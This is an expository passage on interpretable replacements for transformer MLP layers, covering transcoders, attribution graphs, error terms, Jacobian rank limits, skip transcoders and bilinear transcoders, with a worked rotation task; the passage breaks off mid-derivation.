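# Interpretable replacements for transformer MLP layers that go beyond a single encoder nonlinearity

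## Transcoders, attribution graphs and error terms

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. It currently focuses mainly on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in a text to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which apply a nonlinear function at each position separately. MLP layers are hard to inspect directly, so researchers often train and study a replacement layer, which imitates the MLP layer's input-output map in a form people can read. The standard replacement layer is the transcoder, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time.

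A transcoder has a single nonlinear step, so a researcher can calculate exactly how much each unit contributed to each later unit using only multiplication and addition. The single step also limits what the transcoder can imitate, and whatever it fails to reproduce goes into an unexplained error term. Several groups have since designed more expressive replacement layers to try to shrink the error while keeping the arithmetic simple.

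### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one block of the network as two additions:

x_mid = x_pre + attention output

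x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. When a later unit applies a linear function to the stream, the result is the sum of that function applied to each term.

The plain MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = W_2 σ(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2

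The matrix W_1 maps the vector to a larger set of hidden units, the neurons. The function σ acts on each neuron separately; a common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. W_2 then maps the result back to the residual stream. Many recent models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated linear unit (GLU) instead. Each neuron of a GLU takes two linear readings of the input, g_i and u_i, and its activation is

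a_i = σ(g_i) u_i

A GLU neuron multiplies two functions of the input, one of which gates the other, while a plain neuron applies a nonlinearity to a single linear function of the input.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and changing its activation alters the behaviour tied to each. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron serves many concepts. Neurons are also rarely at exactly zero, so it is hard to say when one is "on". Explaining a single output in terms of neurons may therefore involve thousands of small contributions, each through its own nonlinearity.

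Researchers still disagree about how bad the problem is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as trained dictionaries do. Some researchers now prune and correct the model's own neurons instead of training new units.

### The transcoder

The transcoder was developed from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with the unit that activates it, is called a feature. A researcher can use one SAE to find the features before an MLP layer and another to find those after it, but still has to analyze the MLP itself to learn how the first set produces the second.

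An earlier feature's influence on a later one through an MLP depends on the input, because that influence is a derivative and the MLP's slope changes from one text to the next. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text might show that this feature activates a later one, but it would not show whether English surnames activate the same later feature on other texts, or whether the later feature is sometimes inactive when the Polish-surname feature is active.

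A transcoder avoids the passage by learning the MLP's map itself:

a(x) = σ(W_enc x + b)

f(x) = W_dec a(x) + b'

Here x is the MLP's input and f(x) should match its output. Row i of W_enc is the encoder direction e_i of feature i, which sets how strongly the feature activates. Column i of W_dec is its decoder direction d_i, which the feature writes to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The dictionary is wide, often 32 times the dimension of the input or more. Dunefsky and colleagues used ReLU for σ and trained by minimizing

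‖MLP(x) − f(x)‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₁

The first term rewards accuracy. The second sums the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Later work often builds sparsity into σ. TopK keeps only the k largest activations, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy on three models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. In a blind comparison, raters found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features. At least at this scale, features trained to model the MLP's computation appeared no harder to interpret than features trained to represent activations.

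### Linear attribution

Take a source feature s in an early layer, with activation a_s and decoder direction d_s, and a target feature t in a later layer, with encoder direction e_t and bias b_t. Before its nonlinearity, the target computes a preactivation:

h_t = e_t · x + b_t

The vector x is the residual stream at the target's layer, a sum of everything written so far. Put transcoders in place of the MLP layers, and each earlier MLP output becomes a sum of terms a_i d_i. The source feature appears in that sum once, as a_s d_s. Its direct contribution to h_t is therefore

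a_s (d_s · e_t)

Information can also travel from s to t through attention layers, and two nonlinearities lie on that route. An attention head computes weights that say how much each position draws from each other position, then applies a fixed matrix to whatever it draws. The weights depend on the residual stream in a nonlinear way. Normalization steps, which rescale the stream before each layer, divide by a number that also depends on the stream. The standard remedy is to run the model once on the prompt, record the attention weights and the normalization denominators, and hold them fixed. Every route from s to t is then a fixed matrix. With P for the sum of these matrices over all routes, the full edge is

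A(s→t) = a_s (P d_s) · e_t

For the direct route alone, P is the identity, up to the recorded normalization factor. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) computes these edges by backpropagating from the target with all nonlinearities frozen. One backward pass gives every edge into that target, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features.

For example, suppose two source features are active at 2 and 3, their weights to the target are 0.5 and −0.2, and nothing else contributes. The edges are 1.0 and −0.6, which sum to the target's preactivation of 0.4. The target's own nonlinearity doesn't affect this decomposition because it is applied after the sum.

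Now put a second nonlinearity between the two layers of features, so that the target reads a middle unit

m = ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1.5)

When both sources are 1, m is 0.5. Removing either source reduces m to 0. Measuring by removal therefore gives each source a contribution of 0.5, and the two sum to twice the actual value of m. Multiplying slope by activation gives each a contribution of 1, for a total of 2, which is even further off. When the second source is 0, the first has no influence on m, so no single number describes the connection from the first source to the target. A product a_1 a_2 has the same problem, since each factor sets the weight of the other. One can freeze the middle unit in its observed state, as one freezes attention, and recover a linear graph for that prompt, but the graph then no longer explains why the unit was in that state.

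### Weights and activations

In the direct edge a_s (d_s · e_t), only a_s depends on the prompt. The dot product d_s · e_t is computed from trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues used this to infer what features do without reading the texts that activate them. For one feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they traced strong contributions from features whose weights linked them to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", then confirmed this by reading the texts that activate it.

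The weights alone can mislead because millions of features share one residual stream, so almost any two have a nonzero dot product, even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no evident relation to games. Reweighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together ranked more sensible connections at the top. However, the corrected figure no longer depends only on the weights, and it handles inhibition poorly because a feature that reliably suppresses another is seldom active alongside it.

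Freezing attention also means that a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" preceded it. Frozen normalization can mislead too. Barez and colleagues point out that a large intervention would change the normalization denominators in the real model, while the frozen version keeps the old ones. More expressive replacements for MLP layers solve neither problem.

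### Attribution graphs and the error term

For a given input, the error term is the difference

ε(x) = MLP(x) − f(x)

An attribution graph describes one prompt and treats ε as a fixed vector. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the candidate outputs, and one error node for each layer and position. Edges from features follow the formula above. Edges from error nodes have size (P ε) · e_t, because the missing part of the MLP output also reaches later features. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph shows how much of a feature's activation came from the error but not where the error came from.

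With the errors added back and the nonlinearities frozen, the network of features exactly reproduces the original model's activations on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the features compute things the way the model does. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the feature network and the original model and compared the effects. One layer after the perturbation, the directions of change agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew over further layers.

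The researchers' own replacements were cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. One for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. When the researchers ran the 18-layer model on the reconstructions without adding the errors back, its top prediction matched the original model's on about half of a set of test prompts.

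Two scores measure how much the errors matter in a given graph. The completeness score is the share of input to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance, that comes from features and embeddings rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes. One error early in a chain lowers the replacement score much more than the completeness score. On one example prompt, ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement.

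In the worst case, error nodes hide the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled letters. Almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal any further. A replacement trained on ordinary text is likely to fail on such unusual inputs. This is a problem for safety work, where unusual inputs are often the ones that matter. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, also warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its flow starts at error nodes.

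### What the measures capture

L0 is the average number of units active on a token. It is a proxy for the effort of reading an explanation, since each active unit needs an interpretation. But L0 counts every unit equally. A transcoder feature writes along a single direction, while a unit in a more complex design might apply an entire matrix, so two replacement layers with the same L0 could differ greatly in how much there is to interpret.

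FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the average squared error divided by the variance of the true output:

FVU = E‖MLP(x) − f(x)‖² / E‖MLP(x) − E[MLP(x)]‖²

A perfect replacement has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0. One that always returns the average output scores 1, and a worse one scores above 1. FVU weights errors only by size, whether or not later layers use the directions they lie in. A small error in a direction that determines the next word can therefore change the model's output more than a large error in a direction that later layers don't use.

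Researchers check how a replacement affects behaviour by swapping it into the model and running the model on text. One measure is the change in cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is the average negative log probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. Another is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities p and the altered model's q, which is Σ p log(p/q). The change in cross-entropy can stay near zero while individual predictions shift, because gains on some tokens can offset losses on others, whereas KL divergence is above zero whenever the predictions differ. Neither measure is very informative when the layer has little effect on the model's predictions, so Dunefsky and colleagues also report the loss with the layer's output fixed at its average, as a worst case for comparison. Both measures are averages over a chosen body of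 text, so rare inputs barely affect them.

FVU and KL divergence can rank replacements differently. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of an MLP layer in Gemma 3 4B and passed the result through a trained linear map. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a clearly higher FVU. They conclude that some of what a transcoder reconstructs does not affect the model's behaviour.

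A replacement can score well on all of these measures and still compute its outputs by a different mechanism from the original layer. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example. The true layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, which two ReLU units per coordinate can compute exactly. A transcoder trained on random inputs found this solution. Olah then made a single input, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on this input and outputs the answer. This feature reduces the number of active units and keeps the error low, but the original layer has no corresponding feature.

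The Jacobian exposes the difference. It is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, and it describes how the layer responds to small changes. In Olah's example the true Jacobian is diagonal, because each output depends on its own coordinate. The memorizing feature adds entries off the diagonal, as if the three coordinates influenced one another. Jacobian alignment turns this into a score: flatten both matrices into long vectors and take their cosine similarity,

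alignment = ⟨J_f, J_MLP⟩ / (‖J_f‖ ‖J_MLP‖)

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and sums them. The score is 1 for Jacobians that agree up to scale and 0 for unrelated ones. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, used it to compare kinds of replacement layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski measured about 0.3 for a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B. That is low for a layer whose purpose is to imitate another. Part of the reason is that a transcoder's Jacobian can have a rank no higher than the number of active features.

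Alignment also has limitations. It is a cosine, so it ignores overall size, and a replacement that responds half as strongly as the original can still score 1. It covers only very small changes to the input and can miss thresholds a short distance away. Olah warns that if alignment becomes a training target, the transcoder can raise its score through features with large weights and strongly negative biases, which supply the right derivatives while hardly activating. Olah also doubts that a perfect score is desirable. A concept spread over ten neurons should leave one large component in the Jacobian and nine small ones that reflect what else those neurons do, and a clean explanation of the concept need not include the small ones.

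### Where a single nonlinearity falls short, and a test task

Because the preactivation is linear, a transcoder feature cannot respond to arbitrary combinations of inputs. For example, a feature meant to detect that two numbers sum to 5 should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The preactivations of the first two pairs add up to the same total as those of the other two, so if the first two are positive, at least one of the others must be as well. Ameisen and colleagues derive this constraint and find that transcoders work around it with "lookup table" features, each for a narrow case such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. Lindsey and colleagues object that other work suggests numbers are represented geometrically, in which case a simple transformation could do the arithmetic. The lookup table gives the right answers but splits one operation into many entries.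 They argue that covering everything a model computes this way would take an astronomical number of features.

A five-number problem isolates the difficulty. The input is a pair (c, u). The context c is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The vector u has four independent entries, each with mean zero and a value between −1 and 1, and u is independent of c. The target is

y = c · Ru

where R is a fixed 4×4 rotation. The task stands for "in this context, apply this linear map". One possible R sends (u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄) to (−u₂, u₁, −u₄, u₃). With u = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8), the target is (0.2, 0.5, −0.8, 0.1) when c is 1 and all zeros when c is 0.

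A layer that always returns zero is exactly right on 90% of inputs, but its FVU is still 1 because all the variance lies in the other 10%. The target's Jacobian with respect to u is R when the context is on (c = 1) and zero when it is off. Cosine similarity with a zero matrix is undefined, so Jacobian alignment on this task compares R with a layer's Jacobian over u only at inputs where c = 1.

Any design that goes beyond the transcoder raises three questions. The first is whether the nonlinearity it recovers is a product of two readings, a choice between linear maps, or a second threshold. The second is how it changes the error term, and whether the part it removes becomes interpretable or only improves the fit. The third is whether feature-to-feature attribution stays linear and computationally practical. An ordinary transcoder is hard to match on the third, because each direct connection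 has a fixed weight and attribution takes one backward pass per target.

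## The rank limit of a standard transcoder, and the skip connection

A transcoder with K active features can respond to small changes in its input along at most K independent directions, however many features its dictionary has. The MLP layer it imitates can usually respond along many more. A skip connection, which adds a fixed linear function of the input to the transcoder's output, partly removes this limit.

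### The rank of the Jacobian

Let A be the set of features active on an input x. As long as a small change to x neither switches a feature on nor switches one off, a ReLU transcoder is a linear function plus a constant, and its Jacobian is

J_f(x) = Σ_{i∈A} d_i e_iᵀ

Each term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank 1. It maps a change in x along the encoder direction e_i to a change in the output along the decoder direction d_i. A sum of K such matrices has rank at most K. If x changes in a direction perpendicular to the encoder directions of all the active features, the output doesn't change. TopK and JumpReLU transcoders have a Jacobian of the same form, since they differ only in the rule for which features are active.

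The Jacobian of a gated MLP layer is a similar sum with one term per neuron:

J_MLP(x) = Σ_n w_n [σ'(g_n) u_n G_n + σ(g_n) U_n]ᵀ

Neuron n reads g_n and u_n along the directions G_n and U_n, and writes along w_n. Neurons are rarely exactly zero, so nearly all of them contribute, and the rank can reach the full width of the residual stream, which is 2,560 in Gemma 3 4B. Each MLP layer in that model has 10,240 neurons. One transcoder that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested on it has an average of 47 active features per token. On a token with 47 active features, at least 2,513 independent directions of change in the input have no effect on the transcoder's output.

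How much this matters depends on the singular values of the true Jacobian, s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ …, which measure how strongly the layer responds along successive independent directions. The best approximation of rank K keeps the K largest and drops the rest. Its cosine similarity with the true Jacobian is

√(Σ_{i≤K} s_i² / Σ_i s_i²)

No transcoder with K active features can have a higher Jacobian alignment on that input. If all 2,560 singular values were equal, a transcoder with 47 active features could reach an alignment of at most √(47/2560), or about 0.14. The transcoder's measured alignment is about 0.3, so the real layer must respond much more strongly in some directions than in others.

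The rank limit explains only part of the low score. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the MLP with only its most active neurons, keeping as many as the transcoder had active features. This reduced MLP has the same rank limit, but in late layers its alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's and most of the way to the ceiling. The transcoders could therefore have matched the layer better with the same number of active features pointing in other directions.

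Widening the dictionary doesn't raise the rank limit, because K counts only active features. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the alignment of transcoders seemed to worsen with size. Their sparse mixture of linear transforms avoids the rank limit by letting each active unit apply a whole matrix.

### The test task with ReLU features

On the test task the rank limit does no harm as long as four features may be active at once. When the context c is 1, the target is the rotation R applied to u, a map of rank 4. Two features for each coordinate reproduce it:

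p_i = ReLU(u_i + c − 1)

n_i = ReLU(−u_i + c − 1)

When c is 0, neither sum can exceed zero, because u_i lies between −1 and 1, so both features are off. When c is 1, the features are ReLU(u_i) and ReLU(−u_i), and their difference is u_i. Let r_i be column i of R. If p_i writes along r_i and n_i writes along −r_i, the output is

f = Σ_i r_i (p_i − n_i) = c · Ru

The fit is exact, with an FVU of 0. Four of the eight features are active when c is 1 and none when c is 0, so L0 is 0.4. For u = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8), the active features are p_1, n_2, p_3 and p_4, with activations 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, and their contributions add up to the required output (0.2, 0.5, −0.8, 0.1). The Jacobian over u is R, so the alignment is 1.

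The number of features needed grows with the rank of the map. A rotation of a 2,560-dimensional vector would need 5,120 features built this way, with 2,560 of them active whenever the context is on. A transcoder with fewer active features can only approximate the map. On the four-dimensional task, a transcoder limited to two active features could use them for the two entries of u that are largest in magnitude. If the entries are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, its FVU is 0.2. Its Jacobian has rank 2, and since all four singular values of R are 1, the alignment is √(2/4), or about 0.71. Choosing the largest entries keeps the output error low, but small changes in the other two entries don't affect the output.

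The eight-feature solution has two other weaknesses. No single feature represents "apply R", so a reader who labels the features gets eight descriptions of the form "entry 3 is positive, in this context" and must reconstruct the rotation from them. The solution also uses thresholds where the target is a product, and the two agree only when c is 0 or 1. If c were 0.5, the product would halve each entry of u before the rotation, turning the 0.8 into 0.4. The transcoder would turn the 0.8 into 0.3 and the other three entries into 0.

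### Addition as a lookup table

Transcoders break up arithmetic in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" and found several parallel paths. Some approximate the sum, and another computes its last digit. On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the lookup-table feature for that pair, and that feature promotes answers ending in 5. A full table for last digits has 100 entries, one for each ordered pair.

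When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. Pushing against the pair feature spread the answers over a range of about 5. These interventions show that the directions carry information about the last digit, but not that the model looks up the pair, since disturbing the same directions would also disturb a model that computed the digit by a rotation.

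As the previous section explained, a transcoder with a single nonlinearity can't have a feature for "the sum is 5". Ameisen and colleagues point out that the model's own neurons face the same constraint if each applies its nonlinearity to a sum of inputs, so the model itself may use some of the table. Gated neurons are less constrained. Let s be the sum of the two numbers, and take a gated neuron with the readings g = s − 4 and u = 6 − s, and ReLU as its σ. For whole-number sums, its activation is positive only when s is 5. A transcoder needs several units to imitate this one neuron.

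Evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated neurons, suggests that transcoders don't always do this. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in that model to 28 neurons in one MLP layer, whose responses repeat periodically as the numbers increase. Shabalin and Piotrowski then examined three public transcoders and found features that closely match these neurons, with similar grid-like activations over pairs of numbers. Removing these features' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had a strong effect. The grid here is in the original layer, and the transcoder copied it. We don't know whether the same is true of Claude 3.5 Haiku's pair features.

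### A memorized data point

Olah's toy model makes it easier to tell whether a transcoder has copied the original mechanism, because that mechanism is known exactly. Two ReLU features per coordinate compute an absolute value. Olah draws each coordinate of the training data uniformly from −1 to 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise sets it to 0. The sparsity penalty applies a tanh to the activations. Because tanh levels off for large values, this penalty comes closer to counting active features than the usual sum of activations does.

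When 5% of the inputs are copies of the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the feature that memorizes this point contributes

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, with a weight λ and a threshold b that keep it off for most other inputs. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates also rotated slightly, so that they no longer activate on p.

A feature of this kind forms only if the training data repeats a point and training penalizes active features. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether the feature appeared. The penalty matters because representing the repeated point p takes three ordinary features but only one memorizing feature. If p makes up 5% of the inputs, memorizing it reduces the average number of active features per input by 0.1.

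The saving reduces the rank of the Jacobian. At p, the original layer's Jacobian over the first three coordinates is the identity matrix, which has rank 3. The memorizing feature alone gives λ times a matrix of ones, which has rank 1 and a cosine similarity of 1/√3 (about 0.58) with the identity. Because each active feature adds at most 1 to the rank, any penalty on active features also favours low-rank Jacobians, whether or not the original layer's Jacobian has low rank.

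Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a term to the training loss:

‖J_MLP(x) − J_f(x)‖_F²

The subscript F means the sum of the squares of all entries. Computing two full Jacobians for every token would take a lot of computation, so Olah estimates the term from random vectors. If the entries of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ‖(J_MLP − J_f) v‖² over many draws approaches the full sum, and each draw needs the derivative in only one direction. In the toy model, the added term eliminated the memorizing feature, but the features for the three repeated coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

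The method has the two problems described in the previous section. A transcoder can match the right derivatives using features that barely activate, and a perfect match may not be desirable. To address the first, Olah suggests also penalizing the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the product of the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors. The second affects how much the rank limit matters. With K active features, the matching term can't fall below Σ_{i>K} s_i², the part of the Jacobian that the best rank-K approximation leaves out. If many of the small singular values are side effects of superposition, as Olah suspects, the missing directions matter less than their number would lead us to expect. But if these values reflect transformations the model relies on, the transcoder misses real computation. Olah describes the note as preliminary, and we can't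 use the toy model to tell which view is right because its original layer has no superposition.

### A layer that has the form of a transcoder

Transcoders do much better when the original layer is sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations on any token. The layer's output is therefore a weighted sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron, and researchers can score an interpretability method on how well it finds them.

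The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, giving both 8,192 features with eight active. For each true vector, they found the most similar decoder direction in the trained dictionary, then averaged the cosine similarities. The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder's normalized error was also lower, at 0.01 against 0.038. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the transcoder benefits from having a harder task, because there are fewer ways to get a low error with the wrong features. It must predict the MLP's output from the layer's input, while an SAE receives that output and only has to reconstruct it.

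They also tested whether the transcoder outperformed the SAE only because its formula matched the layer's. With four or 16 active features, or with other sparsity rules, the formulas differed, but the transcoder still outperformed the SAE on every measure. With four active features, for example, the transcoder scored 0.661 and the SAE scored 0.378.

This is good evidence that imitating a computation reveals more about it than describing its output does, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary MLP layers. The original layer has only eight active neurons, so its Jacobian has a rank of at most 8 and a transcoder with eight active features loses nothing to the rank limit. Even then, the average similarity was only about 0.7 at an error of 1%, so a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly with noticeably inaccurate features. The researchers also trained an ordinary dense layer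 of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons, which is closer to the situation in most language models.

### The skip transcoder

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) proposed a simple extension, the skip transcoder. It adds a linear map from the layer's input straight to its output:

f(x) = W_dec a(x) + W_skip x + b'

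W_skip is a full matrix that applies to every token, so the features only have to account for the part of the MLP that a linear map can't capture. Without the skip connection, a transcoder must build any linear part of the MLP from pairs of opposed features, as on the test task. A linear part of rank r then requires r active features on every token, while W_skip supplies it without increasing L0.

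"Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability" reports that skip transcoders had a lower reconstruction loss than ordinary transcoders, and that their features were just as interpretable. It also reports that the features of ordinary transcoders were significantly more interpretable than those of SAEs trained on the same model and data. The interpretability scores rate only features, so they don't measure how hard W_skip is to understand, since that matrix has no activations to label.

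Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each in versions with and without the skip connection. The paper gives two reasons for including the connection: MLP layers may be partly linear, and a single concept may be spread over several layers, each of which passes it on with a rotation or some other linear change. Without a skip connection, a transcoder needs new features at every layer to represent a concept that is only carried forward.

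At the same L0, the skip connection lowered FVU for both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. McDougall and colleagues also built attribution graphs for Gemma 3 1B on one prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. With skip connections, fewer features accounted for a given share of the influence on the output.

Some of the improvement in FVU may have little effect on the model's behaviour. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a learned linear path to a replacement made of the MLP's own neurons, its FVU fell but its KL divergence didn't. They also tested how well single units identify concepts, by training a classifier on one unit at a time for 113 tasks. Two public skip transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, beat the models' own neurons on only eight and six tasks. Seven transcoders for other models, or with other training recipes, did so on 12 to 18. This is weak evidence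 against the skip connection because the models and recipes differ, but it leaves open whether features stay equally useful by every measure. Other designs aim for larger gains in accuracy. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, 2025) reports that one of them, the Mixture of Decoders, outperforms transcoders at equal sparsity in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

### Attribution through a skip connection

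Attribution stays linear with a skip connection. Leaving the recorded normalization factor aside, one MLP layer now changes the residual stream from x to

(I + W_skip) x + W_dec a(x) + b' + ε(x)

where I is the identity matrix. Take a source feature s and a target feature t with one such layer between them. The source's contribution through the residual stream and this layer is

a_s (d_s · e_t) + a_s (W_skip d_s) · e_t

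Both terms are proportional to a_s, with weights that are the same for every prompt. The usual backward pass computes their sum, with one additional matrix multiplication per layer and position. This adds little computation because, for a dictionary of 262,144 features on Gemma 3 4B, W_skip has about 6.6 million parameters, while the encoder and decoder together have about 1.3 billion.

However, the skip connection makes the edges harder to read. Suppose the source is active at 2, d_s · e_t is 0.1, and (W_skip d_s) · e_t is 0.4. The edge has a size of 1.0, of which 0.2 comes directly from the source feature's output and 0.8 from that output after the skip connection transforms it. The graph shows both parts as one arrow and doesn't label the larger one. With ten layers between source and target, the product of ten factors (I + W_skip) expands into 1,024 routes, because the signal can go through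 or around each skip connection. The edge is the exact total of these routes, but the graph doesn't show what any of them does.

When W_skip captures part of the error term, a researcher can trace that part back to earlier features instead of stopping at an error node, but does not learn what the transformation means. The skip connection also makes graph sizes harder to compare. It moves some of the MLP's computation from the graph's nodes to its edges, so a graph may have fewer nodes only because its edges represent more of the computation.

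The new Jacobian is

J_f(x) = W_skip + Σ_{i∈A} d_i e_iᵀ

W_skip can have full rank, so the transcoder's Jacobian can too. But W_skip is the same on every input, so it cancels when we subtract the Jacobians at two inputs. If K features are active on each input, the difference has rank at most 2K, which still limits how the transcoder's response can vary between inputs.

On the test task all of the difficulty lies in that variation. Consider the best linear map with no features at all. Since u has mean zero and is independent of c, a term in c alone or a constant can't reduce the error, which leaves a map of the form Wu. Least squares gives W = 0.1R, the average of R over the 10% of inputs where it applies and zero over the rest. The error on each input is (c − 0.1) Ru, so

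FVU = E[(c − 0.1)²] E‖Ru‖² / (E[c²] E‖Ru‖²) = 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9

For the example vector u = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8), this map returns (0.02, 0.05, −0.08, 0.01) whether the context is on or off. When the context is on, the output is a tenth of the right size, and when it is off, the output should be zero. The Jacobian alignment is still a perfect 1, because 0.1R points in the same direction as R and the score is computed only on inputs where c is 1.

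The linear path doesn't help here either. If W_skip were R, the output would be right when c is 1, but four features would have to be active to cancel the rotation on each of the other 90% of inputs. The eight-feature solution does better with W_skip set to zero. To switch a linear map on and off with fewer active units, a replacement layer must be able to multiply one part of the input by another.

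## Bilinear transcoders

A bilinear layer applies two linear maps to its input and multiplies the results elementwise. It is a gated linear unit without the function σ on the gate, so multiplication is its only nonlinear step. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, pointed out that researchers can analyze such a layer with linear algebra even though it is nonlinear. A bilinear transcoder is a bilinear layer trained to imitate an ordinary MLP layer. On the test task it can switch the rotation on and off exactly, but its output depends on pairs of features, which complicates attribution.

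### The interaction matrix

The layer computes

g(x) = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Hidden unit j takes two readings of the input, w_j · x and v_j · x, where w_j and v_j are row j of W and of V. It multiplies the readings and writes the product along p_j, column j of P. Multiplying everything out gives output k as

g_k(x) = Σ_a Σ_b B_kab x_a x_b, where B_kab = Σ_j P_kj W_ja V_jb

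The numbers B_kab form a third-order tensor. Each entry is the weight of one product of two input coordinates in one output. The tensor describes the layer completely and is the same for every input.

Attribution usually concerns the output along a single direction q, such as the encoder direction of a later feature. Along q the layer gives

q · g(x) = Σ_j (q · p_j)(w_j · x)(v_j · x) = xᵀMx, where M = Σ_j (q · p_j) w_j v_jᵀ

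Since xᵀMx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀMᵀx. We can therefore replace M with the average of the two matrices without changing the output:

Q = ½(M + Mᵀ)

Q is the interaction matrix for q. It is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors z_i of length 1, and

q · g(x) = xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (z_i · x)²

The output along q is now a weighted sum of squares. An input component along an eigenvector raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative, regardless of the component's sign. If only a few eigenvalues are large, only a few input directions matter much for q.

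A single hidden unit contributes at most two eigenvectors, because a product is a difference of two squares:

st = ¼(s + t)² − ¼(s − t)²

Two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign are therefore the mark of a product of two readings.

### An exact solution to the test task

A bilinear transcoder can solve the test task with four hidden units. Every row of W selects the context c, row i of V selects u_i, and P is the rotation R. The hidden units are therefore c·u_1 to c·u_4, and the output is c·Ru, which gives an FVU of 0 and a Jacobian alignment of 1. The solution also holds for values of c between 0 and 1, where the eight ReLU features of the previous section fail.

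Let ρ_k be row k of R, so that output k is c(ρ_k · u). Write ĉ for the unit vector along c in the five-dimensional input, and give ρ_k a zero in that position. The interaction matrix for output k is

Q_k = ½(ĉρ_kᵀ + ρ_kĉᵀ)

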